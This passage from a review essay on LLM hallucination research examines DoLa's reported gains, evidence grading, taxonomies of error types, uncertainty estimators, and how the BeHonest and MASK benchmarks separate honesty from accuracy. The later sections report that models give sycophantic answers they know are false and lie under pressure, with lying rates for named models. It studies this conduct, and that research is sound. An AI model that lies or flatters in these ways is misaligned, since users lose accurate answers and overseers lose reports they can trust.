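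Some of the details they provide are wrong. They list GPT-4 among the models tested with DoLa, but GPT-4 only judged the answers. Their row for Mind's Mirror, a method for training small models, gives the same tasks, metrics, models and datasets as the row for an unrelated method called EVER. The last cell of that row gives GPT-3.5 and T5-Base as the main models used in the experiments, but the row's list of models omits T5-Base.

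The other reviews weigh evidence better outside this sample. Huang and colleagues report that a separate team tested methods for editing a model's weights and found that the methods generalised poorly and worked well only on some architectures. This is close to an independent replication and would change a developer's decision. Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30% to 60%.

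Lamba and colleagues go furthest, with a table of results, costs and limitations for 11 techniques, but the results measure different things. Only four rows clearly give a change in accuracy or consistency, such as RAG's gain of 10 percentage points on one question-answering dataset. The row for fact-checking gives an AUC-PR of 93.42, which measures how well a detector performs rather than how many errors were removed. The row for confidence calibration gives a calibration error on tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The table attributes the largest gain, 32.6 points on TruthfulQA, to one method, but the citation is the one the main text gives for a different method, a fact-checking system called Self-Checker. Readers therefore can't rank the techniques by comparing these numbers.

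### One gain, from the paper to the reviews

The abstract of the DoLa paper reports that the method improved LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA. The figure refers to the share of answers that were both true and informative. The full results, without and then with DoLa, are more mixed:

| LLaMA model | Truthful, of all answers | "I have no comment", of all answers | True and informative |
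|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
| 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

The largest gain, for the 33B model, came with a fall in truthfulness. Without DoLa, this model output "I have no comment" for more than a third of the questions, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. With DoLa, it answered most of them. For instance, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it answered that they make it harder to hide instead of giving no comment, and the benchmark's scoring model marked this as false.

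Whether DoLa reduced hallucination in the 33B model depends on the denominator. False answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6% of all questions but fell from about 61% to 47% of attempted questions, assuming every "no comment" counted as truthful. With DoLa, the model answered more questions and was right more often when it did. That may well be an improvement, but it isn't what most readers would understand by a 17-point gain in truthfulness. The paper's table contradicts its claim that DoLa consistently enhances truthful scores.

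The reviews leave out all of this, including the number and the fact that one model became less truthful. Tonmoy and colleagues write that DoLa "consistently improves truthfulness", Huang and colleagues write that it shows potential to make models more factual, and Zhang and colleagues only describe how it works.

### Evidence grading in medicine

Medical reviewers have standard ways to prevent this kind of loss. PRISMA, a 27-item reporting checklist, requires them to account for the studies they excluded and to describe how they searched, how they judged each study's risk of bias and how they assessed their confidence in the overall evidence. They also have to report what each study found, with an effect size and a margin of error. PRISMA covers only what reviewers disclose, so a review can follow it fully and still summarise poor studies.

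GRADE is a system for rating how far to trust a body of evidence. Reviewers give each outcome, such as deaths or side effects, a certainty of high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies.
- Inconsistency: studies that disagree without a clear reason.
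- Indirectness: different patients, treatments or outcomes from those the reader cares about.
- Imprecision: too few patients or events.
- Publication bias: signs that unfavourable results never appeared.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large.

None of the four mitigation reviews rates its remedies this way. Lamba and colleagues come closest. They use a PRISMA-style flow diagram and say they recorded the strength of evidence for every paper, but their mitigation table has no column for it.

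The reviews present DoLa's headline gain as real but omit how certain a similar gain would be today. In a rough rating of that certainty, imprecision isn't a problem, because with 817 questions the margin of error on each gain is about 5 points. The risk of bias is modest, because although the team used TruthfulQA to choose which layers to contrast, it had only two to four groups of layers to choose from. Inconsistency is a problem if the outcome is truthfulness, because one of the four models got worse. Indirectness is a much bigger problem for anyone running a current chatbot, since the tests used LLaMA models from 2023 and a benchmark with known faults. A fair reviewer would probably conclude that the gain was real but that the certainty of a similar gain today is low or very low.

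### Whether the field moves too fast for this

Reviewers of language model research have a reasonable case for not averaging results across models. A drug is the same substance ten years later, but a method tested on Llama 65B in 2023 may do nothing for a model trained in 2026. An average across such different models could be precise yet apply to none of them. Even within the DoLa paper, the average gain of about 14 points hides a drop in truthfulness for the 33B model.

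This is a good reason to avoid pooled estimates but a weak reason to leave out results. A table that already lists the model and the metric needs only one more column for the score and the baseline. Fast change makes these details more important, because readers can discount a result if they know it came from a 2023 model. GRADE doesn't require a pooled estimate either, and reviewers can treat evidence from an outdated model as indirect.

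Lack of time isn't a convincing excuse, since Zhang's team updated its examples before publication. Alansari and Luqman collected mitigation results on the four most widely used datasets, so the work is feasible. The best response to rapid change would be to retest the main mitigation techniques on one set of current models, as *OpenHalDet* did for detectors. This comparison would also go out of date, but researchers could repeat it.

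### Which remedies recent evidence supports

Retrieval has the strongest case of the mitigation techniques. The 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues showed that even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored. A retrieved passage can supply those facts, as well as facts the model never learned. But retrieval doesn't guarantee that the answer will be faithful to the retrieved text. In the 2025 HalluLens tests, models often reverted to common knowledge when a document contradicted it.

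The same study indirectly supports checking a draft, since writing out intermediate steps helped models recall facts they had missed at first. This fits the idea behind Chain-of-Verification, that a model can often give a more accurate answer than its first one, although Chain-of-Verification uses different steps. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines the method with retrieval because a model without outside data may confirm its own mistakes. Dhuliawala's team had suggested this combination three years earlier.

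Abstention reliably reduces the number of wrong answers because a model that answers fewer questions makes fewer errors. It is harder to get a model to decline only the questions it would get wrong. The HalluLens results compare different models, so they can't measure how well a particular training method would teach this.

The case for DoLa is the weakest of the four. Its published gains were measured on old models, and most users of commercial chatbots can't apply it. Researchers still study it, however. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) describes DoLa, Chain-of-Verification and RAG as ways of reducing hallucination, and examines whether reducing hallucination also reduces creativity, a possible drawback that the reviews mention only briefly.

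The surveys' categories had little influence on how these remedies were developed. RAG is older than all of the main surveys. Chuang and colleagues cite Ji's survey for a definition of hallucination as departure from facts seen in training, although that survey defines it as departure from a source. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite the same survey as background but sort remedies into their own three groups: changes to training, changes to generation, and the use of tools. Neither team divides its results into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and removing the citation would not change either experiment. Some researchers did use the terms. For example, Tonmoy and colleagues describe EVER, which checks each sentence as the model writes it, as correcting both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

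## Whether the type of error predicts which method works

Classifying hallucinations by type helps a developer choose a method if different types need different treatment. Doctors distinguish bacterial from viral infections for this reason, since antibiotics work only against bacteria. If each detector and remedy works equally well on every type of hallucination, the classification may still help to describe errors, but a developer can ignore it when choosing between methods.

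The surveys by Ji's and Huang's teams both assume that different types of hallucination need different handling. Ji's team points out that extrinsic content can be correct and worth keeping, and Huang's team matches remedies to causes. But to show that a remedy works best where a survey lists it, researchers would need to apply the same methods to several types of error and score each type separately.

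### What researchers count as a hallucination

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), by Hazel Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment of this kind and an audit of 91 earlier papers on text models. The papers come from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and all have "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 32 (35%) define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 count any factual error, 19 count output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4 count output that is inconsistent with itself.

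Kim's team prefers to limit the term "hallucination" to confident errors, since a wrong answer that sounds sure gives the reader no reason to check it. If a model is asked who Afonso II's mother was and answers "Urraca, I think, but I'm not certain," the answer is wrong but is not a hallucination by this definition.

The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them its hypotheses. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. Half or fewer chose sensitivity to prompt wording, which the team's test measures.

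Some of the audit's labels are debatable. It lists HalluLens among the papers that count any factual error, although Bang and colleagues argued in that paper for separating hallucination from factuality. The audit also criticises papers for turning to outside knowledge before trying simpler fixes. Of the papers it followed to this stage, it classed 14 as needing new knowledge, and 11 of those had not tested whether errors persist after rewording. HalluLens is one of the 11, but it is a benchmark and isn't meant to fix errors.

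### Asking the same question in other words

For the test, Kim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with 30 paraphrases, three instructions such as "Return a concise answer only", and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. None of these variations gives the model new information. In a second version, they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

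Let C be the original prompt together with all its variants. A question that the model got wrong at first gets one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if the answer is correct for at least one prompt in C
- expressed uncertainty, if no answer is correct but at least one expresses doubt or declines to answer
- confabulation, if every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt

Suppose a model wrongly names Urraca when a user asks who Afonso II's mother was. If it correctly names Dulce when asked who gave birth to him, the error is a semantic illusion. If it gives a wrong name every time without expressing doubt, the error is a confabulation, even if the wrong name varies. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah.

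The labels are fairly stable. Labels from ten paraphrases agreed with those from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the ten paraphrases are among the 30. The random settings affected the wording of answers more than the labels. Llama's answers had identical wording across conditions only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. The team also checked whether the paraphrases hinted at the answer, and found that the typical paraphrase made the correct answer about as probable as the original question did.

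The labels may not measure knowledge, because one correct answer is enough to label an error a semantic illusion. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question but has a 5% chance of guessing right. If its guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in ten tries and 79% in 30. Real guesses tend to repeat one another, so the true effect is smaller. Still, Calderon and colleagues set a much stricter standard, requiring a model to answer correctly more than half the time.

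Kim's team calls the confabulation rate an upper limit on the knowledge a model can't reach, because adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The labels do change only in that direction, but the rate could still underestimate what the model doesn't know if lucky guesses are common.

### How 14 methods did on each type

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published detection and mitigation methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA without access to documents. Each method received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

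The table gives the labels' shares of all wrong answers, followed by average results for the methods that rely on uncertainty:

| Version of the test | Measure | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| | Missed by detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| | Corrected, of flagged errors | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
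| With "I don't know" invited | Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| | Missed by detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| | Corrected, of flagged errors | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The type of error strongly affected correction. Methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and almost none of the confabulations, a gap much wider than the variation between methods. The evidence for an effect on detection is weaker. Without the invitation, these detectors missed the two types about equally often. Across all methods, confabulations were 6% less likely to be caught, a small difference given that individual miss rates varied by around 25 points.

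Inviting the model to say "I don't know" moved most confabulations into the expressed-uncertainty column, but it did not change the answers to the original questions. At least 30 of the 32 points in the lower half of the table are questions that the model first answered wrongly without any sign of doubt, and it expressed doubt only in response to a different prompt.

Kim's team treats a high detector score on these answers as a failure because they are not hallucinations by the team's definition. But a user who asked the original question still got a confident false answer, so flagging it was correct. The result is more useful for separating persistent errors by whether the model expresses doubt when invited to. Detectors missed 31% of the errors where it did and 50% of those where it didn't. The second figure is only a rough guide because it averages widely differing detectors over a small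 group of errors.

### How much of the gap follows from the definitions

An error is labeled a semantic illusion if at least one new attempt corrected it, and a confabulation if none did. Any method that in effect gives the model another try should therefore do better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were never given the rewordings used to label the errors, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This rules out leaked labels, but the labels still reflect how often a new attempt succeeds.

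A fairer baseline would be to reword the question and keep the new answer. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. The tested methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, so they probably work better than rewording alone. This comparison is rough because the average success rate for paraphrases may be higher than the median, and plain rewording was not one of the 14 methods tested.

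The results for methods that supply outside knowledge are more informative because they don't follow from the definitions. These methods corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, while methods that act while the model is writing, or on the finished answer, corrected almost none. This supports the idea that persistent errors need new information. However, the outside-knowledge methods also did better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, and most confabulations went uncorrected. Kim's team suggests that success depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact.

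The best uncertainty signal also seemed to depend on the type of error. Doubt expressed in words worked best for finding expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations. Of the uncertainty signals, those from inside the model detected confabulations best, and methods that compare repeated answers corrected the most semantic illusions. Each group has only two to four methods, and two methods belong to two groups, so a single good or bad method could change the ranking.

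The study covers two fairly small models and short factual questions, so it doesn't show whether the labels work for summaries or long answers. Assigning the labels also requires an answer key, so a developer can't label live chatbot replies, but could label a few hundred test questions and use the results to choose between better prompts and a search tool.

### Which uncertainty scores track which hallucinations

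The reference against which a hallucination is judged, such as a source document or the training data, might also predict which method will detect it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, using Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. It used RAGTruth for errors about supplied documents and the three new tasks in HalluLens for errors about what a model should know from training.

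The table gives the average AUROC over the three models, where 0.5 is chance. Sequence probability is the probability the model gave to its whole answer. Semantic density measures how closely repeated answers match the main one in meaning. The attention score is computed from the weights the model gives to earlier tokens.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
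| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic density was one of the best estimators on short questions from Wikipedia but worse than chance on RAGTruth. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings of the estimators using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model and changed the task, τ averaged 0.09 to 0.13. When they kept the task and changed the model, τ was 0.71 for LongWiki, 0.66 for PreciseWikiQA, and about 0.3 for the other two tasks. Choosing an estimator because it did well on a different task is therefore little better than choosing at random.

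The table doesn't show that document errors and knowledge errors need different detectors. Semantic density's scores range from 0.42 to 0.75 across the last three columns, which all concern extrinsic hallucination as HalluLens defines it. The tasks also differ in answer length and in what counts as an error. On RAGTruth, counting tokens did as well as the best estimator in the table. For the larger Llama model, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

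Agnimo's team made a cleaner comparison within RAGTruth, using the same answers and models for both types of error. RAGTruth's annotators had separated conflicts with the document from baseless additions, two categories close to Ji's intrinsic and extrinsic types. The estimators that were best at finding conflicts were mostly also best at finding additions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for the smaller Llama, 0.85 for the larger one and 0.93 for Mistral. Conflicts were somewhat easier to detect for every model, but knowing the type of error would seldom have changed which estimator to try first.

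Two details weaken this result. Many answers contained both types of error and counted towards both rankings, which tends to make the rankings more alike. The team also scored the estimators on how much of each answer was hallucinated, instead of whether it contained any hallucination. The correlation between the two rankings became negative (−0.12 to −0.56) when the team ranked the estimators by how much the remaining answers improve as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It was positive (0.18 to 0.72) when the team ranked them by how closely their scores correlated with the hallucinated share, so the reversal depends on the measure.

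These models are also old and weak by current standards. They got between 86% and 93% of the scored PreciseWikiQA answers wrong, which leaves few correct answers to compare with the errors.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Another way to classify hallucinations is by whether a particular detector can catch them. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) does this for detectors that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embedding models learn to place related texts close together, whether or not the texts are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both natural answers to a question about Australia's capital, so their embeddings should be close together.

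Marín derives a prediction for each of three types:

| Type | Position of the answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Closer to the question than to the source | Detectable from the two distances |
| Confabulation | Outside the region of plausible answers | Detectable from its direction |
| Factual error within the frame | Among the plausible answers, but false | Not detectable |

Marín and Kim's team use "confabulation" differently. If a model answers "Sydney" however the question is worded, Kim's team would call that a confabulation, but Marín would call it an error within the frame.

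For unfaithfulness, let θ(a, b) be the angle between the embeddings of two texts. The proposed index is

SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source).

An index value above 1 means that the answer is closer to the source than to the question. Correct answers in HaluEval averaged 1.18 and hallucinated ones 0.91, and the index reached an average AUROC of 0.805. These results fit the prediction, but plain cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two embeddings are, detected hallucinations better, with an AUROC of 0.941 on the same data. The index may still help to explain errors.

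HaluEval also makes detection look easy, because ChatGPT wrote most of its false answers on request. To get more natural errors, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. Simple embedding comparisons picked out the correct answer in 69–78% of these pairs, compared with 88–97% for HaluEval. They did much better when the false answer used vocabulary from a neighbouring subject. For example, the non-expert might describe the repair of misfolded proteins when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works. Accuracy was 88% in subjects where people tend to make this mistake, but 57% in areas such as programming, where a wrong answer can keep the form of a right one. All 212 false answers came from one person, so another person's mistakes might give different figures.

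TruthfulQA tested errors within the frame, since its true and false answers often share most of their vocabulary. The directional method scored 0.535, which is not clearly different from chance. Cosine similarity scored 0.365, so it tended to rank the false answers above the true ones.

A classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 0.731, which seems to contradict the prediction. Marín attributes this to style, because TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more hedged than its false ones. That is plausible, but a fair test would use answers matched in length and tone. The prediction is also partly true by definition, since an error belongs to this type only if its embedding lies among those of plausible answers. There is no formal proof that embeddings can't separate such errors from true answers, and the argument applies only to detectors that rely on embeddings. A web search can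 show that Canberra is Australia's capital even if the right and wrong answers have nearly identical embeddings.

### Reference or behaviour

Error types based on reference are essential for deciding what to check an answer against, but they are little help in predicting which uncertainty score will work. In the RAGTruth comparison, which comes closest to isolating Ji's distinction, mostly the same estimators worked best for both types.

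Error types based on the model's behaviour predict more about which remedy will work. If rewording a question sometimes produces the right answer, better prompting has a reasonable chance of fixing the error. If rewording never does, outside knowledge is the best of the tested options, though it usually fails too. Some of this predictive power comes from how the types are defined, and the advantage is small for detection. On current evidence, a developer should use the reference to decide what to check, then reword the questions the model got wrong to decide how to fix the errors.

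The comparison is still indirect, because Kim's team tested questions without documents and Agnimo's team did not reword any prompts. A direct test would take requests from RAGTruth that led to conflicts or baseless additions, reword each one about ten times, and then apply the same remedies to all of them. If rewording usually removed the conflicts but not the additions, the two classifications would largely coincide, and Ji's types would predict which remedies work after all.

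## Whether surveys merged honesty with factual accuracy

A model can give a false answer because it has the fact wrong, or because it has the fact right and states something else. A hallucination benchmark marks both answers wrong, but better information would help only in the first case. Honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what it believes, so far as anyone can measure its beliefs. Researchers usually treat a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a different one.

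### Four kinds of statement

The question about Afonso II's mother, who was Dulce of Barcelona, can illustrate all four combinations of truth and belief:

| | The model believes its answer | The model does not believe its answer |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | It believes she was Dulce and answers "Dulce" | It believes she was Urraca but answers "Dulce" to please the user |
| False answer | It believes she was Urraca and answers "Urraca" | It believes she was Dulce but answers "Urraca" to please the user |

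A model that gives a true answer it doesn't believe is lying, at least if it means the user to accept the answer. A model that gives a false answer it believes is making an honest mistake. A fact-checker would accept any true answer, including the lie, while a test of honesty would accept any answer the model believes, including the mistake.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system, for any statement S:

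- honest: if the system states S, it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true
- truthful: if the system states S, S is true

A system that is honest and has only true beliefs must be truthful, because it states only what it believes. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee that its statements are true. A fully truthful system is almost certainly honest, presumably because a dishonest one would need extraordinary luck to never say anything false. But this doesn't hold for a system that is truthful only most of the time, since a chatbot that gets 90% of its answers right could be lying in the other 10%.

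Confident guesses are harder to classify. A model may have no settled belief about Afonso's mother and answer "Urraca" anyway. This is dishonest by the definition above, because the model states something it doesn't believe. But it isn't a lie in the usual sense, because the model doesn't believe the answer is false. Many hallucinations are probably guesses of this kind, so whether hallucination counts as dishonesty depends a lot on how one treats guesses.

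Although Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness, they argue that rules for AI should mainly require truthfulness. A fact-checker can test a statement without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. Requiring only honesty would also leave a loophole, because a system rewarded in training both for making a false sales claim and for passing honesty checks can do both by coming to believe the claim. They therefore propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as such.

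### Belief and honesty in the main surveys

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, by Ji and colleagues, does not include what a model believes in its definitions, causes or metrics. It comes closest with a cause it calls parametric knowledge bias, in which a model relies on its stored knowledge over the text it was given. Such a model may well be asserting what it believes. The summary that corrects the year of the Ebola vaccine without saying so is a hallucination under the survey's definition, but it may be both honest and true.

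Huang and colleagues' *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* goes much further, reporting evidence that a model's activations contain an internal belief about whether its own statements are true, and that its output can differ from this belief. The survey calls such behaviour sycophancy, which usually means telling users what they want to hear. Sycophantic models sometimes choose a clearly wrong answer that they are aware is wrong. The survey traces the problem to training on human feedback, because both human raters and the models trained to predict their ratings sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

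This is the distinction between honesty and accuracy, but it appears only in their list of causes, not in their types of hallucination. If a model names Urraca to please a user, they would class the answer as a factual contradiction, just like a sincere mistake. "Sycophancy" is also too narrow to cover every case where a model's output differs from what it believes. A model could misstate a fact because its operator's instructions favour the false version, even if the user would prefer the truth.

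Zhang and colleagues explicitly merge honesty with factual accuracy. Developers often aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and the survey states that honesty here "just refers to the minimization of hallucinations". It gives the example of training that raised GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA. By this definition, a model that hallucinates less because it has learned more facts counts as more honest.

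Elsewhere the survey uses "honest" differently. In its discussion of fine-tuning, "honest samples" are training examples in which the model admits that it can't answer, such as "Sorry, I don't know". But the survey also classes a reply that begins with the same words as "under-informativeness", which it treats as a separate fault. The two classifications are consistent only if the model knew the answer in the second case, and the survey's example doesn't show that it did.

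Zhang's team also lists sycophancy, overconfidence and snowballing among the causes of hallucination. Snowballing can also involve a gap between belief and output, because a model that has made an early mistake may keep producing text that supports it, even when it can recognise the mistake. The survey treats this as a problem with how models generate text, which may be right, since a model can get stuck on a wrong answer without aiming to mislead the reader.

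| Topic | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No role in definitions or causes | Internal belief that can differ from output | Models that can recognise their own errors |
| Sycophancy | No role in definitions or causes | A cause, from human feedback | A cause, from human feedback |
| Limits of knowledge | Stored knowledge that overrides the input | Rare, recent and copyrighted facts | Models that overestimate what they know |
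| Expressed uncertainty | No role in definitions or causes | Fine-tuning that never lets a model decline | Praised in training data, but also listed as a fault |
| Honesty and accuracy | Silent | Separated in the causes, merged in the types | Merged |

### A survey of honesty that brings accuracy back

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides honesty into two abilities. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to recognise what it knows and doesn't know, so that it can decline to answer or express doubt. Self-expression is its ability to faithfully express the knowledge it has, whether from training or from the prompt. The division is useful because a model can fail at either one alone. It might know that it is unsure and hide this, or know a fact and fail to state it.

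Researchers still rely on accuracy when they try to measure these abilities. To test self-expression, they usually choose questions that a model "knows" and calculate the share it answers correctly. Some benchmarks treat anything on Wikipedia as known, although, as the survey acknowledges, a model may not have retained a given page. These benchmarks penalize a model that never learned a fact as much as one that conceals it.

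Other benchmarks sample several answers from the model being tested and treat a question as known if enough of them are correct. This is better, but it can't detect an honest mistake. If a model sincerely and consistently believes that Afonso's mother was Urraca, the test classifies the question as unknown, and by its scoring the model should have answered "I don't know".

Measures of confidence have a similar problem. The survey presents the Brier score as a measure of calibration. It is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a perfectly calibrated model always reports confidence p, its expected score is

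p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.09. One that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence gets 0.25, which is worse, although both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. Expected calibration error, the survey's other main measure, compares average confidence with average accuracy and gives both models a perfect score of 0.

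A third approach doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Researchers ask a model the same question in several ways and measure whether its answers agree. The sycophancy rate, for instance, is the share of answers that change after a user states an opinion. However, a model that tells the same lie every time is consistent, and a model that changes a wrong answer after a helpful remark raises its sycophancy rate.

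Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether honesty should mean agreement with the world or with the model's own beliefs, and they leave the question open. Their usage leans towards the first, since they list "confidently presenting wrong answers" as dishonest behaviour. Many of the methods they list for improving honesty also appear in the hallucination surveys, including contrasting a model's layers, checking a draft and training a model to abstain. Much of the survey therefore covers hallucination research, although it presents honesty as a separate subject.

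### BeHonest

In *BEHONEST*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested nine models in ten scenarios, grouped into self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency. The self-knowledge tests include questions nobody can answer, such as whether humans will discover alien life. GPT-4o declined only 31% of the unanswerable questions, and the best model, Mistral 7B, declined 50%.

For answerable questions, the benchmark calculates a self-knowledge rate:

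(known questions answered correctly + unknown questions declined) / all questions.

If a model never declines, the second term is zero and the rate comes entirely from correct answers. Chern's team reports that declined questions contributed a negligible amount for the models tested. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 50.9%. A model that knew little could have scored well by admitting its ignorance, but in practice the rate mostly reflected how much a model knew.

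The deception tests depend less on factual knowledge, but Chern's team attributes the Llama 2 models' low lying rates on them to weak reasoning instead of honesty. In one test, the model plays a party game as a werewolf, who must hide its identity to win. GPT-4o lied in 97% of these cases and Llama 2 13B in only 7%, largely because the Llama model tended to reveal that it was a werewolf. In another, the model has to steer a burglar away from an expensive object, and some Llama 2 models failed because they announced that they were creating a red herring.

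Chern and colleagues also count sycophancy as deception, but put a closely related behaviour under consistency. They test that behaviour by having the user ask "Are you sure?" and propose a random wrong answer. Llama 3 70B kept its original answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. A model that changes its answer might be flattering the user or might have been persuaded. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency tests can't separate deliberate dishonesty from inability.

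### How MASK measures lying

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate honesty from accuracy. They argue that many benchmarks presented as tests of honesty measure whether a model's beliefs are correct. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 defined honesty evaluations as testing whether the model provides accurate and factual information. They also point to TruthfulQA, on which the newest large models score better, possibly only because they know more. That criticism applies more to people who report TruthfulQA as a measure of honesty than to its designers, who called it a test of truthfulness.

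The benchmark has 1,000 public examples and 500 kept private to reveal whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a fact that the team can verify, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has these steps:

1. Apply pressure. A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example while it drafts a press statement, but does not tell it to lie.
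2. Elicit the belief. A neutral prompt asks about the fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions approach it indirectly.
3. Extract the answers. A language model works out which version of the fact each response commits to, if any.
4. Compare. Software checks the statement made under pressure against the belief, and the belief against the truth.

A model lies when its statement differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. With yes-or-no facts, a lie can therefore be true. For example, a model that wrongly believes poverty was below 5%, but writes under pressure that it was above 5%, has made a true statement and still counts as lying. The test doesn't count a lie if the model avoids the question or if its neutral answers disagree with one another.

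The prompts come in six types. Some pressure the model to misstate widely known facts, ask it to defend an earlier falsehood, or ask it to continue a draft that contains one. Others invite invented statistics or disinformation. In the last type, private instructions supply the facts and encourage the model to mislead the user about them. The team skips the belief questions for this type because the instructions already give the model the facts.

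The results cover ten leading models from early 2025 and one very small model. The "neither" column contains all remaining cases, including evasive answers and cases with no consistent belief.

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Neither (calculated) | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% | 19.6% | 31.8% | 63.3% |
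| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 20.7% | 30.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% | 24.7% | 32.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

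Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same accuracy, but Gemini lied much more often. A benchmark of factual knowledge would not show this difference. The paper's text says no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, but its full results give 47.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the team ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if any of the ten answers was a lie, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%.

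### Larger models and lying

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. Larger models were therefore more accurate but not more honest. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so the negative correlation does not show that smaller models are more honest. Llama 3.2 1B has both the best honesty score and the lowest share of explicitly honest answers of any model in the full results. In most cases it was evasive or had no consistent belief to contradict.

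Ren and colleagues checked for this by excluding cases where the model had no consistent belief. The correlation between size and honesty stayed negative but weakened, and it disappeared on the version with ten attempts. The evidence that size does not make models more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less honest.

The Qwen 2.5 models give some support to the stronger claim. Among answers that were either explicitly honest or lies, the share of lies rose from 49% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 68% for the 72-billion-parameter model. But some of the smaller model's "lies" may only be confusion, because a weak model's answers to two yes-or-no questions will disagree about half the time if they are unrelated.

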